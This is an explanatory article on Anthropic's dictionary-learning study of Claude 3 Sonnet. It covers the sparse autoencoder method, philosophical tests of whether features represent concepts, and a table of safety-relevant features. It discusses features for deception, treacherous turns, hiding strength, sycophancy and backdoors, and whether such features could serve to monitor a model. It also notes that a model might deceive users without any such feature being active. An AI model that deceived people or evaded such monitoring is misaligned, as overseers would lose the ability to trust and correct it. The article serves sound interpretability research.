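# Safety-relevant features found by dictionary learning on Claude 3 Sonnet

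## How features were extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet

Claude 3 Sonnet was a large language model, a neural network that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. The AI company Anthropic released it on 4 March 2024 as one of a family of three models. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) placed it between the inexpensive Haiku and the stronger Opus.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on 21 May 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) split Claude 3 Sonnet's internal activity into millions of components called features. Many features respond to one recognisable subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or bugs in computer code. Some respond to text about deception, flattery, bias, power-seeking or dangerous weapons. When the team set one of these features to a high value, Sonnet's output changed to match.

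These results interest people who work on AI safety because developers cannot tell from a model's answers alone whether it is deceiving them. If part of the network represented the concept of deception, developers could in principle monitor it for signs of deception. How close the paper comes to this depends on what a feature is. A deception feature may only respond to text about deception, it may show that the model has a concept of deception, or the model may use it when composing its own answers. The last possibility matters most for safety and is the hardest to establish.

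Templeton and colleagues studied the version of Sonnet then in public use, which Anthropic had fine-tuned, or trained further, to act as an assistant. The method also works on the base model, the text predictor that exists before fine-tuning. Because Sonnet was a commercial product, they withheld some details for safety and competitive reasons, including the model's size and the units on some plots.

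### Why single neurons are hard to read

Sonnet is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the network holds a long list of numbers, and every layer adds its output to that list. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The layers also contain neurons, units that each output one number. An obvious way to study the network is to take one neuron at a time and look for the texts that activate it.

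Interpreting individual neurons mostly fails. When the team inspected random samples of 50 neurons and 50 features by hand, the neurons were much harder to interpret and were typically active in several unrelated contexts. If a neuron is active on recipes, court rulings and lists of dates, its activity on a new sentence is weak evidence of what the network is doing with that sentence.

The paper relies on two hypotheses. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a meaningful concept as a direction in its activation space. If the residual stream holds D numbers for each token, those numbers specify a point in D-dimensional space, and the point's distance along a concept's direction gives the strength of that concept. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), who tested Anthropic's claims on a different model in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, illustrate the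 idea with a well-known result from 2013. Researchers took a language model's vector for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and got a vector close to the one for "queen". Ronge and colleagues add that linearity holds in many cases but not all, and may be best seen as a useful simplification.

The superposition hypothesis adds that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of D dimensions has room for only D directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network can use these extra directions with only a little interference between concepts, as long as few concepts are present at once. If the hypothesis is right, each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts, which would explain why neurons are such poor units of study.

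Templeton and colleagues say they are fairly persuaded that features and superposition form a useful theory, but concede that researchers have not tested it much. They consider it quite plausible that the model represents some concepts as curved, multidimensional shapes instead of single directions. A method that searches only for directions would then split one such concept into several pieces.

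### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

If activity is a sum of a few directions out of a very large set, then recovering that set, called the dictionary, is a standard problem known as dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that solves this problem approximately. In October 2023 the same team had used one on a single-layer transformer. Sonnet is several orders of magnitude larger than that model, according to Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), and it was not known whether the method would work at that scale.

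An ordinary autoencoder is trained to rebuild its input from a narrow middle layer, which forces it to find structure in the data. A sparse autoencoder has a middle layer much wider than its input, and training pushes all but a few of that layer's units to zero for any given input.

The team ran text through Sonnet, recorded the activity at one point in the network for each token, and scaled the resulting vectors by a single constant so that their average squared length equals D, the number of dimensions in each vector. They also shuffled the records, because an SAE can learn spurious patterns from the original token order. Shuffling was hard at this scale, since even the 2023 paper on the tiny model used 100 terabytes of training data.

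The first half of the SAE, the encoder, takes an activity vector x and computes one number for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of D learned weights, bᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A feature is therefore either off or on to some positive degree.

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from those numbers:

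x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each feature has its own D-dimensional vector dᵢ. The decoder multiplies each vector by the strength of its feature, adds the results, and adds a learned constant vector c.

Training adjusts all the weights so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the SAE is doing:

Loss = average over x of ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ )

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which adds an amount proportional to the strength of each active feature. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error, and the team used λ = 5. The penalty includes ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the feature's vector, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without increasing sparsity, by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to compensate. The team defines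 a feature's activation as fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ and its direction as dᵢ scaled to length one.

Researchers do not specify in advance which concepts the SAE should find, unlike with a linear probe, which is a direction they fit to labelled examples of one chosen concept. The finished dictionary is therefore a list of millions of unnamed directions, which people or language models describe afterwards.

### A worked example

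Take a model whose activity has only two numbers per token, so D = 2, and suppose that it has to represent three concepts: bridges, cooking and tax law. It can do this with three arrows of length one, spaced 120 degrees apart:

- bridges: (1, 0)
- cooking: (−0.5, 0.866)
- tax law: (−0.5, −0.866)

The two numbers are hard to interpret separately. The first rises for bridges and falls equally for cooking and tax law. The second rises for cooking, falls for tax law, and stays at zero for bridges.

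An example SAE has three features, whose decoder arrows are the three above. To keep the arithmetic short, its encoder weights equal the arrows, its constants are all zero, and λ = 0.4. A token about bridges, at strength 2, produces x = (2, 0). The encoder computes 2 for bridges, −1 for cooking and −1 for tax law, and ReLU turns both negative values into zero. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), a perfect reconstruction. The loss is 0 for the error plus 0.4 × 2 for the penalty, or 0.8.

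Because the three arrows add up to zero, activations of 3 for bridges, 1 for cooking and 1 for tax law would also rebuild (2, 0) perfectly, as would infinitely many other combinations. Their reconstruction error is the same, so the SAE needs the penalty to choose among them. The penalty is 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 for the combination 3, 1, 1, but only 0.8 for the answer with a single active feature. The SAE's designers included the penalty because they assumed that sparse descriptions are the right ones.

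The same penalty also makes training favour activations that are systematically too small. Suppose the bridge feature's true strength is 2. An activation of 2 has no error and a penalty of 0.8, while an activation of 1.8 has a squared error of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.72, for a lower total of 0.76. Researchers call this shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believe it significantly harms their SAEs.

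A token that involves bridges and cooking together, each at strength 2, gives x = (1, 1.73). The encoder computes 1 for bridges, 1 for cooking and 0 for tax law, so the rebuilt vector is half as long as it should be. Better encoder weights would help with some pairs of concepts, but no weights work for every pair when there are three arrows in a plane. Real networks have far more dimensions, so most pairs of arrows can overlap much less than these.

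### The three dictionaries

The team trained SAEs on the residual stream at Sonnet's middle layer. They expected abstract concepts to appear about halfway through the network, after it has processed the raw words and before it settles on an output. The residual stream is also smaller than the layers of neurons, so training takes less compute. Because it sums the outputs of all earlier layers, it should also help with features that are spread across several of them, a problem the team calls cross-layer superposition. They do not claim to have solved this problem, since the method still can't recover a feature that depends partly on later layers.

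The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger dictionary has to be trained for fewer steps. The team varied both and found that the lowest achievable loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. As compute increased, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used these trends to choose the number of steps for the largest of their three dictionaries.

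| Dictionary | Number of features | Dead features | Features left (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

A feature counts as dead if it never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens. Some dead features may be real but extremely rare. Most are probably wasted capacity, and the team expects better training to reduce their number. The share of dead features rises steeply with dictionary size. The largest dictionary has eight times as many features as the 4M one but only a little over four times as many live ones. Anthropic's June 2024 statement that it had found tens of millions of features in Sonnet is correct only if dead features are included.

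In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which for the largest is less than one in 100,000. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, leaving up to 35% that no feature describes. The paper gives no reason to think that this remainder is noise, so a search through the features could miss part of what Sonnet does with a concept such as deception.

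Most of the features do not correspond closely to any single neuron. For a random subset of the 1M dictionary, the team compared each feature with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of these features, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

A code such as 34M/31164353 identifies a feature by its dictionary and its position in it; this one is the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

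Anthropic trained the SAEs on text that resembled parts of Sonnet's pretraining data. This text contained no images and none of the "Human:" and "Assistant:" dialogue that Anthropic used to turn the model into an assistant. Some features still respond to pictures of their subject, which the team takes as a promising sign that the SAEs generalise. The missing dialogue is a more serious gap for safety, because the concern is what the assistant does in conversation, and the SAEs learned their directions from the model's activity on other kinds of text.

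### What the team claimed, and its own warnings

Templeton and colleagues' central claims are that SAEs produce interpretable features for a large model and that researchers can use those features to steer it. Ronge and colleagues treat these claims as the conceptual basis of much of Anthropic's interpretability research. Templeton and colleagues add that many features are abstract. A single feature can respond to the same concept in different languages, in text and images, and in both general discussion and concrete instances. For example, one feature is active on essays about security vulnerabilities and also on code that contains them. The team also claims that its safety-relevant features influence what Sonnet writes in ways that fit the features' labels.

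In the same paper, the team cautions readers against concluding too much from the existence of a feature for lying, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. It regards such features as unsurprising, since Sonnet's training text must have contained many stories of betrayal, sycophants and killer robots. It also says the work does not show that any feature is useful for safety, only that many seem plausibly useful.

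Most machine learning research optimises the quantity that researchers care about, or something close to it. Here the goal is a true and readable account of the model's computation, but there is no ground truth to compare with, so the loss serves as a proxy. The team found that dictionaries with a lower loss tended to be more interpretable, but it has little confidence that this loss is the best one, and no principled way to decide how much reconstruction error to accept for a gain in sparsity. A low loss shows that the dictionary compresses Sonnet's activity well under a particular penalty, but not that Sonnet itself computes with those directions.

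The dictionaries are also incomplete. The team thinks it likely that they are orders of magnitude short of all the features in Sonnet, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model did. Ronge and colleagues object that Anthropic never defines what a complete set would be. They also cite reviewers of the field who see no principled reason why a network's features should be readable by humans, and who suspect that features may become less readable as models grow.

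### Publication and outside access

The paper first appeared on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website where Anthropic's team publishes its interpretability work. In May 2026 the team posted a version on arXiv. In its abstract, the team acknowledges that the set of features is incomplete and that it lacks rigorous methods for judging whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. The first version included both admissions, but deep in its list of limitations.

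According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic notified developers on 21 January 2025 that it would retire Claude 3 Sonnet, and it did so on 21 July 2025. That date applies to Anthropic's own services, while partners such as Amazon and Google set their own schedules. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make past models available again at some point. It also acknowledges that researchers lose the chance to run comparative studies when a model is retired.

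While Sonnet was on sale, customers could send it text and receive text but could not see its internal activity. The paper's feature codes link to public pages of example texts, so anyone can check whether the examples fit a label. In the week of publication, Anthropic also put online a version of Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. The public could talk to it for 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*.

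The closest thing to experimental access was Anthropic's "Beta Steering API", which let selected developers adjust some of Claude's features from their own programs. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek* linked it to the company's recent interpretability research. In the sign-up form, Anthropic offered testers a subset of features, documentation and sample code, but not the dictionaries themselves, and reserved the right to withdraw access at any time. The form does not specify which Claude model testers would steer.

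Outsiders who wanted to test the paper's claims therefore had to work on other models. Ronge and colleagues used the publicly available Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs that others had trained and released. To apply their results to Sonnet, they assume a weak form of universality, the idea that models with similar tasks, data and architecture end up with similar features. Failures and successes on Llama are evidence about Anthropic's claims for Sonnet only as far as that assumption holds.

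## What it means for a model to represent and use a concept

Before researchers can test a feature, on Sonnet or on Llama, they have to settle what its label means. A label such as "deception" can suggest any of four claims:

1. A direction in the model's activity responds to text about deception.
2. The model itself represents deception.
3. That representation contributes to what the model writes.
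4. The model has a tendency to deceive the people who use it.

None of these follows from the one before it. A direction might respond to text about deception only because such text shares some other property, such as the style of spy novels. A model could represent deception without using that representation to predict the next word. It could also use the concept often without deceiving anyone, for example when it summarises *Othello* or warns a user about a scam.

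Templeton and colleagues' distinction between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying roughly matches the last three claims. Knowing about lies requires some representation of deception, and a model that regularly lies has the tendency in the fourth claim. Capability matches less closely. If Sonnet writes a lie after researchers turn up a feature, it was capable of writing one, but the feature may play no part in its ordinary answers. For example, turning up the most hateful features the team found made Sonnet write racist abuse, but the team says this does not mean that Sonnet would write such things in normal operation.

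### Anthropic's two tests

Templeton and colleagues test a feature's label for specificity and influence on behaviour. When the feature is active, the labelled concept must reliably be present in the text. Setting the feature to an artificial value must also change the output in a way that fits the label.

The steering test is persuasive because the labels are written first. People and language models label a feature by looking only at texts that activate it, and the team then steers in contexts where the feature is inactive. The labelling doesn't guarantee that Sonnet will mention bridges when researchers turn up a feature named after a bridge. When it does, the team counts this as compelling evidence that the label matches how the model uses the feature. Ronge and colleagues point out that much then depends on steering, because there are too many features to check by hand, so steering has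 to confirm the labels as well as serve as a tool for safety.

Steering shows that Sonnet's later layers can respond to a direction, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary text, where the feature isn't forced to several times its highest recorded value. The team is more cautious elsewhere in the paper, writing that it "remains unclear" how the model uses the features for ghosts, robots and dangerous AI that become active when a user asks Sonnet about itself. A feature for harmful AI could be active because Sonnet is explaining that Anthropic trained it to be harmless.

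### Freiesleben's two conditions

Ronge and colleagues judge Anthropic's claims by a definition from the philosophy of science. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) proposes that a model represents a concept C in some part U if U becomes active when the model processes instances of C (coactivation), and if removing or manipulating U takes away or changes the role of C in the model's predictions (functional role). For example, part of a network represents addition if it is active every time the network adds, and if the network can no longer solve common addition problems once that part is removed.

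These conditions resemble Anthropic's tests but differ in direction, because specificity is how often the concept is present when the feature is active, while coactivation concerns how often the feature is active when the concept is present, which is sensitivity. Suppose a deception feature is active on 100 texts, 95 of which involve deception, in a dataset with 10,000 deceptive texts. Its specificity is 95% and its sensitivity is just under 1%. It would pass Anthropic's test but fail Freiesleben's, and an alarm based on it would miss almost all the deceptive texts.

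The interventions also differ. Researchers who turn a feature up add a concept where it was absent, while in Freiesleben's addition example they remove a part and check whether the model loses an ability. His phrase "removing or manipulating" could include steering, and the version that Ronge and colleagues quote mentions only manipulation. But researchers who only turn a part up cannot tell whether the model needs it.

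Sonnet has an addition feature that is active on the names of functions that add numbers, including a function that only calls another function that adds, but not on functions that multiply. When the team clamped the feature to five times its maximum while Sonnet read code that multiplies 1 by 2, Sonnet answered 3. It was also among the ten features with the strongest attribution when Sonnet worked through code involving addition. This is good evidence that Sonnet uses the feature to add, but the team does not report removing the feature and finding that Sonnet could no longer add.

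Freiesleben wants removal experiments because of results from image recognition. Researchers had linked as many as 37 units of one network to the concept "airplane" because the units' activity overlapped with airplanes in pictures. When they removed units they had matched to concepts, the network's performance on the affected classes fell by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben takes this as evidence that the units did not represent those concepts. His definition does not rule out SAE features, since a model part can be a combination of smaller parts. He says a network that met both conditions would convince him.

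### Harding's third criterion

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds a requirement that is missing from Anthropic's tests and from Freiesleben's definition. Drawing on the philosophy of cognitive science, Harding suggests that a pattern of activity in a language model represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
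- Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activity could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property on some input.

She offers them as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

Harding measures information with a probe, a classifier that learns to predict the property from the activity. In information theory, the information that activity h carries about a property Z is

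I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before observing the activity, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so H(Z) minus that loss is a lower bound on the information the activity carries about the property. For example, if half of a set of texts are deceptive, H(Z) is 1 bit. If a probe then has an average loss of 0.2 bits, the activity carries at least 0.8 bits of information about deception.

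The model may ignore information that a probe can extract, so the use criterion needs an intervention. Harding's test is to reduce the information about the property, leave the rest of the activity unchanged, and check whether the output gets worse. Reducing the information is difficult because nobody knows how the later layers read the property, so the intervention has to make every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers less certain. Leaving the rest unchanged is difficult because the same activity also carries information about other properties. Suppose a model has to choose a verb to fill the gap in "The man with the children ... at us". If an intervention meant to remove the information that "man" is singular also damages the information about sentence structure, a wrong verb does not show that the model was relying on number.

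Setting a single SAE feature to zero does not meet this standard, because other features may still carry information about deception, and so may the part of Sonnet's activations that the SAEs fail to reconstruct. If the output stays the same, the model may be using that remaining information.

A change in the output is not decisive either, because the feature may matter for fluent text in general. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) distinguishes four things that researchers often confuse. A variable can be present in the activity, an attribution method can assign it an effect, an intervention on it can change the output, and the model can causally use it. None of these implies the next. The paper proposes controlling for the identity of the variable, to show that the effect depends on this variable in particular.

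Harding includes misrepresentation because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some activity in the model can represent a word as a verb when it isn't one. For Harding, a representation is incorrect when it leads the rest of the model to process an input as though it had a property it lacks.

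How Sonnet uses a feature affects how to interpret the feature's activation in the wrong place. If a deception feature is active on an honest business letter and causes Sonnet to warn the user about fraud, Sonnet has misjudged the letter, and that mistake is evidence that the feature represents deception. If the later layers don't use the feature, its label or direction is more likely to be wrong. Both cases count the same in a specificity score.

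Philosophers disagree about Harding's misrepresentation criterion. Some theories equate representing something with carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. Misrepresentation would then be impossible if representing were only carrying information, though looser notions of information avoid this problem. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for its own purposes but keeps counterparts of Harding's information and use criteria.

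The choice of theory matters more for the use criterion. If carrying information is enough for representation, a feature that reliably tracks deceptive text would show that Sonnet represents deception. On Harding's account, researchers would also have to show that Sonnet uses the information. Her criteria concern properties of a model's input, so a feature that met all three for deceptive text Sonnet reads might not be active when Sonnet itself misleads a user.

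### Five meanings of "monosemantic"

The "monosemanticity" in the title of Anthropic's paper is the property of having a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lists five criteria that researchers use to decide whether a unit has it:

- The unit is active on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
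- A short description in ordinary language fits its behaviour.
- It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
- Nobody can split it into smaller components.

Sonnet's feature for monuments and popular tourist attractions, 1M/887839, is active on the Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa, the Golden Gate Bridge and the Sistine Chapel, so its inputs are coherent and its description is short. But the 34M dictionary has a separate feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which suggests that the monuments feature can be split. Whether to call it monosemantic depends on whether one wants readable labels or indivisible units.

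The paper argues that much of the apparent disagreement disappears once researchers see that the criteria serve different purposes. Some provide inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic, and others describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. Only two are part of the definition of monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The monuments feature might meet the second condition in an explanation of how Sonnet recognises travel writing but fail it in an explanation of how Sonnet tells one bridge from another. The feature's example texts cannot show whether it corresponds to a variable that Sonnet uses in its computation.

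In automated interpretability scoring, a language model uses a feature's label to predict how active the feature will be on new texts. The score is the improvement over an uninformative guess. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) treats a high score as evidence that a unit has one meaning, but not as proof.

### Whether features are the model's own units

Saying that a feature corresponds to a variable in the model's computation assumes that the model computes with variables of that kind. A researcher on Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team questioned this assumption in a 2024 personal essay, *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*.

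The weak form of the hypothesis is that networks represent some things as directions, and the researcher thinks considerable evidence supports it. The strong form is that the whole computation works this way. People who work with SAEs often also assume that each direction can be understood in isolation. If the strong form and this assumption were both true, a large enough list of features would describe a model completely, and developers could make it safe by checking the list for dangerous entries. A large collection of readable features, like the one from Sonnet, supports the weak form but provides little evidence about the strong one.

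One objection is that a larger dictionary can learn features that don't match the units the model uses. Suppose a model represents nine kinds of coloured shape using three directions for colour and three for shape. An SAE with spare capacity may instead learn nine features, such as "red circle" and "blue square". The sparsity penalty encourages this. If a colour and a shape each have strength 1 and their directions are at right angles, the penalty is 2 for separate features and about 1.41 for one combined feature. Each of the nine features would have a clear label and could score well on specificity, but none would be a unit the model uses.

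The opposite problem is a unit that the model uses but nobody can label. A program's loop counter has an exact job but doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If Sonnet has internal variables like this, example texts would not show what they do.

The objection with the most serious consequences for safety comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who denied that a system must explicitly represent everything it knows. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another after searching many continuations, though no part of it represents why the move is better. Animals behave in ways that spread their genes without representing that goal anywhere. A model could likewise deceive people through the combined effect of many small habits, with no deception feature active.

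In a later review of the essay, the researcher wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title. The researcher added that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, that still leaves unexplained how the feature understands the concept. One commenter on the essay suggested that existing techniques cannot yet distinguish a false hypothesis from a true one whose features humans can't interpret. The researcher thought it could be tested by finding a structure that clearly has a function in the model but can't be described in terms of single directions, and cited work on multidimensional features. The researcher also argued that if there were one true set of features, a wide enough SAE should converge on it, and knew of no evidence that this happens even in toy models.

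The best defence of SAEs is that their features could help people predict and change a model's behaviour even if the strong hypothesis is false and the features are not the units the model computes with. Similarly, people can predict what a pocket calculator will do by thinking about numbers, whatever form those numbers take in its circuits. Templeton and colleagues' description of features and superposition as a "pragmatically useful theory" is compatible with this view. So is the DeepMind researcher's review, which describes SAEs as useful as an approximation and a tool for exploration.

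According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2025 that researchers should choose tasks that stand in for their real goal and judge a method by its results on them. The paper argues in response that success on such a task is informative only if the method has found structure that also matters outside the task. For example, a deception detector that works on researchers' own test cases deserves trust on a new kind of deception only if it responds to something the new cases share with the test cases.

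The strength of the defence depends on how developers want to use the features. The DeepMind researcher distinguishes finding examples of worrying behaviour from giving exhaustive guarantees. Features that are informative some of the time are enough for finding examples. But the absence of active deception features would show that a model is not deceiving anyone only if the labels were correct, the dictionary was complete and the model could not deceive without explicitly representing deception.

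## The safety-relevant features and the text behind their labels

Checking whether a deception feature deserves its label starts with how Templeton and colleagues found and named it. They had too many features to read one by one, so they first chose a concept they cared about, such as deception, and then looked for features that responded to it.

### How the team searched

The researchers mainly looked for features by running a short prompt about a concept through Sonnet and checking which features were most active on a chosen token. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature in the 34M dictionary was the one for the bridge itself. The next four covered the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. A researcher with only this prompt has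 to choose among the five by reading their labels.

On prompts about abstract concepts, the most active features often concern punctuation, syntax or individual words. The team therefore used sets of prompts and kept a feature only if it was active on all of them. The team often added negative prompts, which were similar but lacked the concept, and dropped any feature active on those. Claude 3 models wrote some of the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good.

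Suppose a researcher wants to find a feature for lying. A prompt about a spy who lies to his employer activates many features, including ones for spies, jobs, storytelling and lying. A second prompt, about a child who lies about homework, eliminates the features for spies and jobs. A negative prompt, about a child who tells the truth, eliminates the one for storytelling. But a feature for the fear of getting caught could remain after all three prompts, and the filter alone would not distinguish it from a feature for lying. The result depends on how well the prompts separate lying from related concepts.

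Negative prompts mattered most for pictures, because some features are strongly active on almost any image. The team showed Sonnet a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and discarded every feature that was also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. The bridge feature ranked first among those left, followed by two features for San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails.

The team found the unsafe code feature, 1M/570621, using a small dataset of secure and vulnerable programs adapted from an earlier Anthropic study of models trained to deceive. It fitted a linear classifier, which uses a weighted sum of feature activations, to separate the two kinds of program, and looked for features that helped to tell them apart. This is the only feature the team describes finding with a labelled dataset rather than a handful of prompts.

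The team also looked at the neighbours of features it already knew. It measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Neighbouring features tend to have related meanings. The inner conflict feature, 1M/284095, is near features for balancing trade-offs, which are close to features for opposing principles and legal conflict. Features for reluctance, guilt and emotional struggle are in a different part of the same neighbourhood.

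Finally, the team ranked features by attribution, an estimate of how much each one pushes Sonnet towards one next word over another, to find features that contribute to its refusals of harmful requests. Attribution is the only one of these methods that uses Sonnet's output. The others select a feature for the text it responds to or for its direction, so on their own they are evidence only that the feature responds to text about the concept.

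Templeton and colleagues argue that such searches are fast and take little effort. A linear probe can require its own dataset for each concept, whereas the dictionary already exists and a search typically takes one or a few well-chosen prompts. Searches can also turn up features that nobody would have thought to look for. When the team asked Sonnet to "forget" something, which a transformer cannot do, its answer was that it had. The team says it might not have predicted that the inner conflict feature would be active just before that answer.

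The drawback is that the researcher decides what to look for and when to stop. With millions of features, someone who searches for "hiding one's strength" will probably find something close, and can easily label it with that concept. The paper does not report how many searches for safety concepts failed.

### How the labels came about

Labels made searching much more effective because they let the team see at a glance what each feature seemed to represent. Language models wrote most of the labels. In a typical procedure, which the research group EleutherAI described in July 2024, a model receives texts that activate a feature, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a short description of what the texts have in common.

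A label written this way describes what the feature responds to, which may not be the most important fact about it. EleutherAI examined a feature in the small language model Pythia. The feature was active on punctuation and function words with nothing obvious in common. Llama, which wrote the labels, could not explain the feature from the texts alone, but could when it was also given the next words the feature made more likely: "her", "she", "herself" and similar words.

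The main text of the Sonnet paper gives features short names such as "Treacherous turns". An appendix lists about 90 features in eleven groups, with longer descriptions. The team says Claude wrote most of these descriptions and people wrote some. It does not specify how many texts Claude saw for each description it wrote, or whether they included texts that activate the feature only weakly.

The example texts come from two public collections, The Pile and Common Crawl, not from Anthropic's own training data. Neither collection contains assistant dialogues, and neither does the text used to train the dictionaries, so the team warns that the examples may not clearly show features related to such dialogues. For each feature, the team collected the texts with the highest activation and a random sample from evenly spaced activation bands between that maximum and zero. The paper prints about five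 short extracts per feature, which the team chose from the top 20 as representative. The linked pages contain the larger sample.

### The main groups

The table covers the main safety-relevant features that the paper discusses individually. Its last column summarizes the printed extracts for each feature, or the team's description where the paper prints none.

| Group | Feature | Name in the main text | What activates it |
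|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 1M/570621 | Unsafe code | Security vulnerabilities; pictures of people bypassing security measures |
| | 1M/1013764 | Code error | Bugs and exceptions |
| | 34M/1385669 | Backdoor | Discussion of backdoors; pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a hidden USB drive |
| Bias | 34M/24442848 | Gender bias awareness | Remarks on how many nurses, teachers or programmers are women |
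| Sycophancy | 34M/19922975 | Empathy, or "yeah, me too" | People who reply that they are orphans too, or have braces too |
| | 1M/847723 | Sycophantic praise | Extravagant flattery of rulers and masters |
| | 34M/19415708 | Sarcastic praise | Mock compliments, many from online arguments |
| Deception and power-seeking | 34M/18151534 | Self-improving AI | Discussion of AI that can program itself |
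| | 34M/21750411 | Influence / manipulation | Ways to win the favour of a boss, a man or an official |
| | 34M/29589962 | Treacherous turns | Companies and people who go back on their word |
| | 34M/24580545 | Biding time / hiding strength | Characters waiting for the right moment, often for revenge |
| | 1M/268551 | Secrecy or discreetness | Black ops, anonymous gifts, secret court orders |
| Dangerous content | 34M/25499719 | Biological weapons | Explanations of why germs could serve as weapons |
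| | 34M/15460472 | Scam emails | Scam and spam emails |
| Model's representation of itself | 1M/80091 | Dialogue speakers / assistants | Scripts and interviews with speaker names such as "Host:" |

In the version posted in 2026, the heading of one steering experiment lists the sycophantic praise feature as 1M/844723, which appears to be a misprint of the number in the table.

The bias group is much larger than the table suggests. The team found many features for racism, sexism, hatred and slurs, but left their examples out of the main text because the most strongly activating ones are offensive. The team adds that weaker activations of these features can, at least in some cases, correspond to subtler discrimination. A reader who saw just the top examples would think these features were only about open abuse.

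The appendix also covers power-seeking, the dangers of AI, weapons of mass destruction, situational awareness and politics. Some of its entries are only loosely related to their group. The power-seeking group includes a feature for political revolution and one for mentions of harm and abuse, such as credit card theft. The deception and social manipulation group includes 34M/12576250, which Claude or a member of the team described as text expressing an opinion, argument or stance. One of the eleven entries under the dangers of AI, 34M/10027251, responds to the computer game *Universal Paperclips* and is most active on words about paperclips and progress in the game. A count of safety-relevant features in Sonnet therefore depends on how broadly the groups are defined.

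### Questions about the model itself

To study the model's representation of itself, the team asked Sonnet four questions: "What is it like to be you?", "What's going on in your head?", "How are you doing?" and "How do you feel?" It then looked for the most active features and excluded any that were also active when a user asked, in the same format, "What is the weather today?"

The paper lists twelve of the remaining features. Five of them concern machines or spirits:

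- androids, cyborgs and other artificial beings
- robots or AI that the text calls "he" or "she"
- AI that becomes self-aware, escapes human control and threatens humanity
- statements that machines lack consciousness, emotions or moral agency
- ghosts, souls and angels

Four other features concern being trapped, giving a positive but insincere answer to "how are you", working in a service job, and being a fictional character who discovers they are fictional. The remaining three features respond to first-person words, reported speech and negation words.

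Templeton and colleagues conclude that Sonnet's representation of its assistant persona draws on common tropes about AI and is heavily anthropomorphised. They caution that active features for dangerous AI or consciousness do not show that Sonnet has malicious goals or is conscious.

The comparison with the weather question removes features that respond to the question-and-answer format but keeps those that respond to questions about anybody's feelings. The feature for insincere answers to "how are you" would plausibly be active whether an AI, a nurse or a character in a novel was answering. Asking a human character and a fictional robot the same four questions would help to separate what Sonnet associates with itself from what it associates with such questions, but the paper reports no such test. The features for negation and for machines without emotions may also reflect the answer that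 Sonnet was about to give.

One feature, 1M/80091, activates especially reliably on prompts in the assistant format. The team speculates that it plays an important role in representing Sonnet's assistant persona and cites a steering experiment as evidence. The feature's example texts are job interviews and scripts with speakers such as "NPC:" and "Secretary:".

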